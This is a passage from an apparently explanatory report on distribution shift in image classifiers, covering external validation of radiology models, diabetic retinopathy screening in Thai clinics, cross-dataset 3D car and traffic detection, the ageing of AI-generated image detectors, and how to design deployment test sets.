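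The auditors recovered most of the lost balanced accuracy without using test labels. They set the cut-off so that the share of children flagged matched an assumed prevalence, which raised balanced accuracy to 86.3%. This method requires a good estimate of prevalence, which a new clinic may not have.

The audit also concludes that training and evaluation choices matter more than the design of the network, because AUC varied by only 0.026 between the eight pretrained designs. But the AUCs in its results table run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. That is larger than the average effect of 0.044 from retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer.

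### How large the drop usually is

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 70 of the 86 did worse on external images, 42 had at least a modest drop, and 21 had a substantial drop of at least 0.10 in AUC. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external performance in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less.

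More recent studies show small losses in AUC. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) looked for CT and MRI studies published since 2022 that reported both internal and external results. Only six of 342 records qualified. Only four of those six gave an AUC for both tests, and their median drop was about 0.03.

The largest loss was in the specificity of a model for detecting broken necks, which fell from 94% on its own test images to 70% on scans of older accident patients. Its sensitivity stayed about the same (85% and 86%). A shifted cut-off would have raised one figure while lowering the other, so the model must have been worse at separating fractures from healthy bones in these patients.

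What makes a model transfer well is less clear. Suleman and colleagues attribute good transfer to training on images from several hospitals, but six studies are weak evidence for this. Yu and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of hospitals or the size of the training set across their 86 algorithms. One of the six studies tested a remedy directly. When computer-generated lesions were added to the training scans of a model for multiple sclerosis, its external AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.933.

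Some models do as well or better on external images. The eye-tumour model had an AUC of 0.88 on both sets. Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues also list a model that predicts which moles in the eye will become cancerous. Its AUC was 0.864 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.931 at another.

Yu and colleagues warn against taking such results as proof that a model generalises. The external images may be unusually clear cases or contain hints such as text burned into the picture. The largest gain in their review was on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. An easy external set can also hide a transfer loss, as ImageNet did for the car classifier trained on PASCAL.

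### Who publishes an external test

All these averages come from the minority of teams that chose to run an external test and publish the result. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, 31% of studies had any external validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 40 of 213 studies, or 19%.

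Most of those 40 used a related public collection, for example by training on one year's edition of a brain-tumour benchmark and testing on the next. Editions of one benchmark can share patients and procedures, so this is a weak test of how a program would perform at a new hospital. That may partly explain why studies with external validation did not report lower scores. In those studies, programs that outline tumours had an average overlap with experts' outlines of 0.905 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.887 in studies without external validation, a difference that could be due to chance.

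A team can also leave a poor external result unpublished, or try several external collections and report the best. Suppose the true drops in AUC average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and teams publish only drops smaller than the average. The published drops would then average about 0.02. Yu and colleagues list publication bias among the limits of their review. Selection can also exaggerate the drop, because a striking failure can be worth publishing. The reviews can't show which effect is stronger, so their averages describe the published tests and shouldn't be used as forecasts for another hospital.

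### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Even a model that stays accurate in a new clinic may be hard to use there. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that could give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90% in the laboratory.

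*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. The researchers watched screenings and interviewed the nurses over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The main difficulty was image quality. Google's developers had trained the system on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

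At first, any patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. The clinics also had to upload each photograph for analysis, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

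However, the system's diagnoses were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

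Accuracy measured only on the images a system accepts leaves out the patients who get no result. If a system gives no result for a fifth of patients and is correct for 95% of the others, only 76% of patients get a correct result. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in Thailand. A benchmark of clear photographs can't show this problem, because the system would accept nearly all of them.

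During the study, Beede and colleagues stopped automatically referring every patient whose photograph was rejected. They had eye specialists review the photograph and the patient's medical records to decide whether the trip was necessary.

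## Driving and traffic cameras: new cities and new camera positions

A program that helps drive a car has to find the nearby vehicles and people and work out where each one is. In a new city, it can recognise all the objects and still fail by misjudging where they are. The best-known gap in this field came largely from such location errors.

### Boxes and overlap

A 2D object detector draws rectangles on an image and gives each one a class and a confidence score. A 3D detector returns a box in space, with a position, length, width, height and the direction the object faces. Many 3D detectors use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.

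Evaluators usually check a box by its overlap with the true one, called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume inside both boxes / volume inside at least one of them

For flat boxes, IoU is calculated from area instead of volume. KITTI, a German driving benchmark, requires an IoU above 0.7 for cars, which is strict. Suppose a detector gets the size of a 4.8-metre car right but puts the box one metre too far forward. The two boxes share 3.8 of the 5.8 metres they cover, so the IoU is 0.66. KITTI therefore counts the car as missed and the box as a false alarm.

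*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the more lenient rule used by nuScenes, another large driving collection. A box matches an object if the distance between their centres, measured along the ground, is within a set limit. Average precision (AP) is the mean over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The misplaced box would match at the 2- and 4-metre limits. A detector that finds objects but misjudges their size loses much less AP under this rule.

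The annotated boxes that models are scored against can also be wrong. A lidar scans its surroundings in sequence, so it records different parts of a moving car at slightly different times and places. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects.

### German and American cars

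*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested lidar-based car detectors across five driving collections. One of them, KITTI, contains clear-weather, daytime scenes from around Karlsruhe. The other four cover American cities, and one of those also covers Singapore.

On clearly visible cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5 on KITTI but only 11.9 on Waymo, which was collected in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The same kind of detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 there, so the American scenes were no harder, and the whole drop came from testing the detector on a different collection from the one it was trained on.

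The KITTI detector had found most of the American cars. To show this, the team took every predicted box that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and corrected its size to match that car's, leaving its position and direction unchanged. This raised AP from 11.9 to 77.1.

The average car's bounding box is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI (9.6 cubic metres), and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 in Waymo (18.1 cubic metres). If a detector centres a box of the average KITTI size on an average Waymo car, the IoU is 9.6/18.1 = 0.53, and the detection fails. A lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the full size from the cars it trained on.

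Wang and colleagues corrected for this by resizing the cars in the training data. They calculated the average difference in car length, width and height between the two collections and added it to the dimensions of every labelled box in the training scenes. They stretched or shrank the lidar points inside each box to match, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The table compares this with other remedies.

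| Method | AP, KITTI to Waymo | AP, Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Train further on resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Train further on ten labelled scenes from the new setting | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Give each detected car its true size (a diagnosis, not a remedy) | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Train on the new setting's own scenes | 85.3 | 82.5 |

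Resizing recovered 41 of the 73 points that the KITTI detector had lost on Waymo. Resizing doesn't require labelled scenes from the new country. When the team used average car sizes from German and American sales data instead, the results were only slightly worse.

Adjusting the predicted boxes directly worked badly because the detector already enlarges its boxes somewhat when the points show a bigger car, so adding the full difference in size overcorrects. For a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, this method still scored 86.1 when the team compared the boxes only as seen from above, so the remaining errors must have been mostly in the boxes' height or vertical position.

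Car size explains much less of the gap between American collections, where resizing helped little and sometimes lowered scores. The average car box in Lyft, a collection from Palo Alto, has an overlap of 0.85 with the average one in Waymo. Yet a detector trained on Lyft scored 64.7 on Waymo, about 21 points below one trained on Waymo, so most of that loss must have other causes. Differences between sensors may be one of them. Waymo's lidars record about ten times as many points per car as the lidar in nuScenes, where even a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1.

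Later work used unlabelled scenes from the new setting. In self-training, a detector's most confident boxes on these scenes serve as labels for further training. *ST3D* (Yang, 2021) reports that this gave better results on KITTI than training on KITTI's own labels.

### The same streets through nine sets of cameras

Detectors that use only cameras have to infer distance from the image, so their estimates depend on the lens and the camera's position. *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes in either can mislead a detector. A lens with 1.5 times the focal length makes a car 30 metres away look as large as one 20 metres away did through the original lens. Raising the camera has a similar effect. On flat road, the tangent of a point's angle below the horizon is the camera's height divided by the point's distance, so a point 20 metres from a camera mounted at 2 metres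 appears at the same angle as a point 15 metres from one mounted at 1.5 metres. A detector that learned distances from the lower camera can therefore place a car 20 metres from the higher one five metres too close.

Small changes in how cameras are mounted can lower scores. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation* (2023), a program drew a map of the road from above, and tilting the cameras by 10 degrees reduced its overlap with the correct map by 17%. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) simulated moving the cameras from a subcompact car to an SUV. Comparing real driving collections can't isolate the effect of such changes, because the streets, weather and labels also differ.

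Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, therefore used a driving simulator to record identical scenes with 14 camera arrangements, or rigs. Nine are distinct designs with 4 to 10 cameras, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine and a heavy lorry. The other five each change one property of the first rig, such as camera angle or number of cameras. The team trained four kinds of detector on one rig at a time, tested them on all nine designs, and calculated a relative gap for each pair:

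relative gap = [mAP(trained on i, tested on i) − mAP(trained on i, tested on j)] / mAP(trained on i, tested on i)

Here mAP is mean AP, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector trained on the SUV rig scores 0.16 on that rig and 0.06 on the sports car's. The relative gap is (0.16 − 0.06)/0.16 = 62.5%. If a detector trained on the sports car's rig scores 0.12 there, then 0.04 of the 0.10 drop is due to that rig being harder, but the formula counts the whole drop. Like the percentage drops that Torralba and Efros used, the relative gap depends on the home score. A loss of 0.05 would be 31% for BEVFusion, which had the highest average home score (0.163), and 56% for Fast-BEV, which had the lowest (0.090).

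Three of the four detectors failed almost completely on rigs with an unfamiliar field of view. Training on several rigs helped only partly. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, with no more scenes in total than for a single rig, and tested it on the other three. It scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than detectors trained on those three rigs. It did better than the average single-rig detector, but not better than the best ones.

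The team also built a measure of how much two camera rigs differ, based on the number of cameras and their positions, angles and fields of view. It ranked the gaps on unfamiliar rigs fairly well for three of the detectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, but the correlation for Fast-BEV was only 0.10. Carmakers could use such a measure to guess which vehicles need new training data before recording any.

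Which camera change does the most harm seems to depend on the detector. For BEVFusion and BEVDet, removing camera position from this measure hardly changed its correlation with the gaps, while removing field of view cut it from above 0.7 to 0.33. Position mattered a great deal only for PETR. Bader and colleagues conclude that position matters most because it received the largest weight in the measure, but the weights multiply quantities in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable.

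The simulation shows that geometry alone can cause large losses, but not how large they would be on real roads. It leaves out lens distortion and colour differences between cameras, and the detectors scored low even on the rigs they were trained on.

### Dashcams and traffic cameras in India

*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) uses real images to compare camera viewpoints within one country. The team gathered about 46,000 labelled images from 3,679 traffic cameras in Bengaluru. These cameras look down from heights of 4 to 8 metres, while dashcams look ahead from 1 to 2 metres. The team trained detectors on this collection and on three others, including IDD, which consists of dashcam images from Indian roads. The table gives one detector's (D-FINE X) mean AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Each row covers only the classes that the two collections share.

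| Other collection | Trained on other, tested on BMD-45 | Trained and tested on BMD-45 | Trained on BMD-45, tested on other | Trained and tested on other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDD (dashcams, India) | 0.468 | 0.823 | 0.261 | 0.444 |
| UA-DETRAC (fixed cameras, China) | 0.284 | 0.828 | 0.577 | 0.649 |
| TrafficCAM (traffic cameras, India) | 0.469 | 0.786 | 0.329 | 0.532 |

On the traffic cameras, the detector scored 0.468 after training on dashcam images and 0.823 after training on traffic-camera images. The dashcam-trained detector scored slightly higher on the traffic cameras than on its own collection (0.444), so comparing its two scores doesn't reveal the loss, as with the car classifier trained on PASCAL.

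Sharma and colleagues attribute the loss to the change of viewpoint. Viewpoint can't be the only factor, though, because TrafficCAM also comes from traffic cameras in India and was no better for training than dashcam images. On a separate set of expert-labelled images from Bengaluru, the best detector trained on TrafficCAM scored 0.39, and the best one trained on dashcam images scored 0.46. TrafficCAM has only about 4,300 images, from few distinct viewpoints. UA-DETRAC has 1.2 million bounding boxes, but they show only about 8,200 different vehicles at 24 locations.

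The score of 0.823 may overestimate performance on new cameras in the same city. The collection has about 12 images per camera, and the team doesn't say that it kept all of a camera's images in either the training set or the test set. If the team split the images at random, nearly every camera in the test set also supplied training images.

The labels may also favour detectors trained on BMD-45. Volunteers made the labels by correcting boxes drawn by another detector. Compared with expert labels, 78.4% of boxes matched, 15.7% were missing and 5.9% were extra. A detector trained on these labels can learn to make the same omissions. Shared omissions are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since a detector trained on just 2,726 expert-labelled images from the city scored 0.703 on other expert-labelled images. All the images show daytime traffic in one city, so the results don't cover traffic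 at night.

### Collections for one setting or for many

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, looked for a general pattern in such losses. They call a collection setting-specific if its makers targeted one kind of place, with similar viewpoints and a short list of relevant classes, and setting-agnostic if it covers many kinds of scene. They trained the same detector on two setting-agnostic collections, COCO and Objects365, which show everyday scenes, and two setting-specific ones, Cityscapes and BDD100K, which show streets from a car.

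The paper's table and discussion differ on which collections were used to train the detector and which were used to test it. The figures below follow the table's labels, which are consistent with the abstract.

| Trained on | COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | **0.376** | 0.046 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Objects365 | 0.286 | **0.198** | 0.268 | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | 0.015 | 0.020 | **0.402** | 0.025 |
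| BDD100K | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.275 | **0.298** |

Detectors trained on street scenes averaged 0.04 on the everyday collections, while those trained on everyday scenes averaged 0.18 on the street collections. The scores in bold cover all of a collection's classes, but the other scores cover only the shared classes, so subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the effect of changing collections.

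Chakraborty and colleagues also describe transfer between collections of the same type as relatively stable, but their scores don't support this, since they range from 0.025 to 0.286. Variety within the training collection may explain the scores better than collection type does. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, and a detector trained on it scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025 on BDD100K.

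The team also tested whether different class names for the same thing caused the losses. They used CLIP to replace each predicted name with the most similar name in the test collection. This raised scores by at most 0.036, so naming differences explain little of the loss.

### Causes that measurement can correct

Datasets also differ in how they draw boxes and define classes. BMD-45's boxes around motorcycles include the rider, while IDD's usually don't. If the rider doubles the height of the box, two boxes that are each correct under their own dataset's rule overlap by only 0.5. Sharma and colleagues therefore left two-wheelers out of the comparison. According to *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), Waymo's single "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages, a related set of street images. Evaluators can merge narrow classes into a broad one before scoring, but splitting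 a broad class requires new labels. As with facial expressions, relabelling a sample would show how much of a gap comes from the labelling rules.

Developers can also measure a camera's height and focal length and correct for them, at least partly. In single-camera detectors, when the camera's height changes, the distance that the network estimates directly and the distance that it calculates from the ground plane err in opposite directions. *CHARM3R* (2025) averages the two, which cancels part of the error. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a longer account of this work, says that the method doesn't fully solve the problem. Kuang and colleagues instead give the network the focal length, the distance to the ground at each pixel and the direction of each line of sight, and they generate training images from random camera positions. They report large gains when moving detectors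 between nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft.

No such correction can supply examples of things missing from the training images. UA-DETRAC has only four vehicle classes, none of them for the auto-rickshaws common in Bengaluru, and daytime images contain no headlight glare. These cases need new data. A small amount can be enough, as with the ten labelled scenes from Waymo, but simply pooling collections can lower accuracy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* that camera-based 3D detectors did much worse when driving collections with different sensors were combined without aligning the sensors first.

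### Detector scores and road safety

A detector's benchmark score doesn't measure how safely a vehicle drives. A self-driving car also combines several sensors, follows objects over time and decides when to brake, and any of these steps can make up for a detector's error or add a new one. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a driverless Waymo car that killed a cat in San Francisco in October 2025, after the cat moved under the stopped car. They point out that the incident doesn't justify blaming any single component.

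AP also leaves out much of what makes an error dangerous. Two detectors can have the same AP and each miss 10% of pedestrians in every video frame, but differ in how often they miss the same pedestrian three frames in a row. This happens to 0.1% of pedestrians if the misses are independent, and to 10% if the detector always misses the same people, perhaps those in dark clothes. A standard AP score also gives a parked car 60 metres away as much weight as one pulling out just ahead. A low AP can also exaggerate how much a detector misses. The KITTI detector scored only 11.9 on Waymo, although it found most of the nearby cars and mainly got their size wrong.

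A safety record is a count of crashes and injuries over a known distance, on particular roads and in particular weather. Estimating that record requires data from the whole vehicle in traffic.

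## Detecting AI-made images: when the world changes after the collection

A test set for a program that detects AI-made images can go out of date even if its makers collected and labelled it well, because companies keep releasing new image generators. The cars and people that a driving program has to find change more slowly.

### Why these test sets age

A detector scores how likely it is that AI made or altered an image. Many detectors rely on faint statistical traces left by the generator. For example, some generators compute a small image and then enlarge it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. A new generator may leave weaker or different traces.

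Sharing an image can also weaken the traces. *TrueFake* (2025) measured this by posting 60,000 real and AI-made images on three social networks. The networks compressed and resized images under different conditions, and X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images* (2024) isolated the effect of sharing by comparing early and late copies of the same AI-made images. AUC was 3.2% lower on average for the latest quarter of copies than for the earliest quarter, and 15.2% lower for the worst-affected detector.

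### Deepfake-Eval-2024

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, usually of a person, that AI made or altered. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected suspected deepfakes from 2024. The items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and from posts on X that volunteers had flagged. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI, such as merged fingers. They dropped any items they couldn't decide on, which left 1,975 images and 2,036 videos.

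The team tested published detectors on the collection, then retrained them on 60% of it and tested them on the rest. The table gives their AUC.

| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
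| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54 for image detectors and from 0.93 to 0.55 for video detectors. Chandra and colleagues describe these as falls of 45% and 50%, although their video figures give 41%. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the image detectors lost more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

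Retraining helped two of the video detectors a lot. GenConViT's AUC had fallen by 0.33, of which retraining recovered 0.19, so at least that much looks like transfer loss. This estimate may be too high, because the collection includes different crops of the same video, and some could have ended up on both sides of the split. The image detectors hardly improved, probably because they had only about 1,200 images to retrain on. (A second table gives NPR an AUC of 0.73 after retraining, but 0.55 fits the paper's average gain better.)

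Commercial detectors did better. The two most accurate image detectors scored 86% and 82%, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90, and the best video detector scored 78%, with an AUC of 0.79. When the two image detectors flagged an image as fake, they were right at least 97% of the time, but they missed 21% and 29% of the fakes.

New generators explain part of the fall in accuracy. GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. After retraining, the difference was only 5%. Selection must also have contributed, since people often used TrueMedia.org for items they couldn't judge themselves. A random sample of what people posted in 2024 would probably have been easier.

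### Results from 2026

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. They paired each AI-made image with a real one on a similar subject. Most of the 15 detectors with published parameters scored close to 50%, which is chance level here. The team then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images and tested them on the rest and on two other recent collections. The table shows the accuracy of three of these detectors and of MAFDNet, the team's own design.

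| Detector | AIGI-26, as published | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench, retrained on AIGI-26 | Treasure-37, retrained on AIGI-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The gains on AIGI-26 show that its images are not impossibly hard to classify. But no detector exceeded 70% on the other two collections, so much of what the detectors learned was specific to AIGI-26.

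The type of error also changed. Before retraining, AIDE and LTD classified almost every image as real and detected at most 4% of the fakes in AIGI-26. After retraining, they classified most of DailyBench as fake, including 79% and 90% of its real images, respectively.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, built a collection with 42 generators, whose images they made from descriptions of real ones. They assigned different but overlapping sets of generators to the training, validation and test splits and to a final, hardest split called Expert. For existing detectors that had not trained on REALIS, mean AUC was 0.871 on the training split and 0.716 on Expert. The team also reported how the score changed as they narrowed the full pool of images down to Expert:

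| Images included | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Full pool after basic filtering | 0.826 |
| Only images whose content and quality are about equally common among real and AI-made ones | 0.809 |
| Of these, only the hardest generators | 0.723 |
| Of these, only images with high quality ratings | 0.716 |

Most of the fall comes from keeping only the hardest generators. Because the team chose them for their difficulty, the fall shows how strongly a detector's average depends on the generators in the test and does not measure ageing. The results also depend on which detectors are included. The eleven that the paper lists individually average only 0.53 on Expert's images from open-source generators, so the 0.716 probably comes from a stronger group.

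Gushchin and colleagues also put the images through chains of one to five changes, such as compression and blurring. The score of DIRE, a detector retrained on REALIS, fell from 0.869 on the unaltered Expert images to 0.657 on the altered ones, where the best retrained detector scored 0.752. The changes made detectors miss more fakes and call more real photographs fake.

Some of the apparent ageing may come from older scores that were too high. The detector RINE has an AUC of 0.973 on GenImage, a popular older benchmark, and 0.547 on Expert. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution between real and AI-made images distorted GenImage results. A detector that relied on these differences as a shortcut would have failed on other collections even when it was new. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that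 attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts.

Detectors for video have similar problems. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), the mean AUC of seven detectors was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. With cut-offs that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, the detectors caught 3% to 7.5% of the AI-made ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch. *DF26* (2026) reports that people also find newer fakes harder to spot, so detectors probably score lower on them partly because they are more difficult.

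For images, the score of at least one new detector drops much less. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces FOX, which has a mean AUC of 0.961 across 33 generators. Its mean is 0.934 on the 14 generators released after the images used to choose the model became public, which implies about 0.98 on the other 19, a difference of less than 0.05.

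### A ranking that reversed

A detector's developers also have to choose which version of it to use. They save copies of the network during training and usually keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. They can instead use weight averaging, which sets each parameter to its mean over several copies to smooth out fluctuations. *PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a collection of real and fake faces, with 39,428 validation images and 10,905 test images held out from both training and selection.

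| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Real photographs called fake (of 5,413) | Fakes called real (of 5,492) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best copy on validation | 98.43% | 88.85% | 1,143 | 73 |
| Average of several copies | 97.67% | 94.76% | 275 | 296 |

The averaged model ranked last on validation but made fewer than half as many errors as the chosen model on the test images. Of the chosen model's 1,216 test errors, 1,143 (94%) were real photographs that it called fake. It called 21% of the real photographs in the test set fake, compared with 2% in validation, but still caught almost 99% of the fakes.

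Where fakes are rare, false alarms would outnumber correct detections, as in screening for a rare disease. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake and both models kept their test error rates, the chosen model would catch 99 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,090 photographs, while the averaged model would catch 95 and wrongly flag about 500.

Nakib and colleagues suspect that the chosen model treats poor image quality as a sign that an image is fake. They had not added any noise or compression to its training images. The model misclassified two of ten example test images, a very noisy crowd scene and a portrait with a strong magenta tint, both real.

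They also blame the luck of picking the highest of many fluctuating scores. But with 39,428 validation images, the standard deviation of an accuracy near 98% is only 0.06 points, so luck in which images were drawn can't explain a drop of almost ten points. The test photographs must differ from the validation ones, even though both come from the same collection. The averaged model did worse on them too, with its false alarm rate rising from 0.4% to 5.1%.

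A different cut-off might have removed much of the chosen model's disadvantage. Nakib and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for both models and did not report either model's AUC on these images. In a sample of 1,000 test images, a simple classifier separated real from fake with 97.8% accuracy using either model's internal features.

The difference between the two test scores is far too large to be sampling error, but it comes from a single training run on one collection of faces. The ranking had only three entries, and two had identical scores, so the team in effect compared two models. On a second collection, the averaged model won on the validation images, but there was no untouched test set. The study shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often, and ImageNet models mostly kept their order on new images. Here, the chosen model led by less than a point on validation, while the two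 models lost 9.6 and 2.9 points with the change to the test images. A small lead in held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence for choosing a model when the images it will be used on may differ this much.

### Passing time and deliberate adaptation

Detectors can get worse over time for two reasons. Companies improve their generators to make better pictures, whether or not anyone is running a detector, and people who want to deceive others may change their fakes in response to detectors. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares new generators to new families of malware that appear after a malware classifier is already in use. A detector's accuracy can fall without anyone noticing, because its users have no labels for the images it misses.

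New generators can greatly lower detectors' scores even when nobody is trying to evade detection. For AIGI-26, researchers made or reused images that nobody had designed to mislead a detector, and most published detectors still scored near chance.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested fixed detectors on 10,866 AI-made images posted on X from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real ones. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI-made images caught fell from 75% to 39% for the detector RINE, from 71% to 42% for another detector, B-Free, and from 82% to 62% for Gemma 3, a general vision-language model. False alarms stayed about the same. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to better generators, but their data can't rule out that people also adapted their fakes, or that X users flagged different kinds of images over time.

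If only the generators change, a test on the newest ones gives a reasonable idea of how a detector will do in the near future. If people adapt to the detector, its score may stop being valid, and a public test set could help them adapt. Chandra and colleagues therefore restrict Deepfake-Eval-2024 to verified researchers until May 2027, when they expect generators to have advanced far beyond it.

### How often to renew a test set

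None of these studies compares renewal schedules, but two give some idea of how fast detection rates fall. RINE's detection rate on X fell by 35 points in about two and a half years, or roughly 7 points every six months on average.

The decline isn't always steady, though. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) ordered 36 generators by release date, from 2017 to 2024, and divided them into nine groups of four. They trained detectors on the oldest group and tested them on the next, then added that group to the training data and repeated the process. The largest drop came when the detectors were first tested on Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of diffusion models, and a smaller one came with its immediate predecessors. Otherwise, detectors trained on older generators often did well on the next group.

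This evidence supports adding new images about every six months, and sooner when a new type of generator becomes popular. A detector that works as well on new generators as FOX does may need less frequent checks, but only further tests can show whether it still does. Small additions would reveal only large changes. With 400 new fakes per round, a fall of 7 percentage points in the detection rate is about two standard deviations of the difference between rounds.

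## How to build and report a test set for a deployed system

A company or clinic that plans to use an image classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on its own images. Randomly splitting an existing collection into training and test images can't measure this. For example, camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave outdoors, photograph the same background for months, so a random split puts the same backgrounds in both sets. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a camera-trap model needs to be tested at unseen sites before anyone relies on it. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) tested a model only on images from the same pool as its training images, and warns that the scores don't show how it would do at a new site or in another season.

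In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, a French wildlife classifier, to 28 classes of British animals and tested it on photographs from MammalWeb, a project in which volunteers upload camera-trap pictures. The study is a useful example, partly because it describes its own problems openly.

### Define the images, then choose the sites

Evaluators should first write down which images the system will receive. For a phone app that diagnoses potato diseases, this might be every photograph that farmers in two regions submit during one growing season, including photographs that are blurred or that show other crops or diseases the app can't name. Leaving these out raises the score. Fergus kept only the 14 species the classifier had a label for, which removed 3,411 of 25,051 candidate photographs. A camera in a wood would still photograph the excluded species, and the classifier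 would have no correct label for them.

The test set also has to cover the decisions that depend on the system. Fergus adapted DeepFaune partly to distinguish native red squirrels from invasive grey ones, for instance in feeders that should open only for greys. But the test set has just three photographs of red squirrels, all from one burst at one camera. No model recognised them, but three photographs of a single visit provide almost no evidence of how often models would fail to recognise red squirrels. Measuring that would require seeking out sites with red squirrels.

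The next step is to choose sites, devices and times. Ideally, evaluators list every place where the system will run and draw some at random, perhaps separately for each region or camera model. Sites that volunteer may have better equipment or more careful staff than other sites. None of the sites should have supplied training images, and the photographs should be newer than the training data and cover the seasons and hours of use. If each site uses a different phone, evaluators can't tell whether a bad result comes from the site or the phone, so it helps to use several phones at each site.

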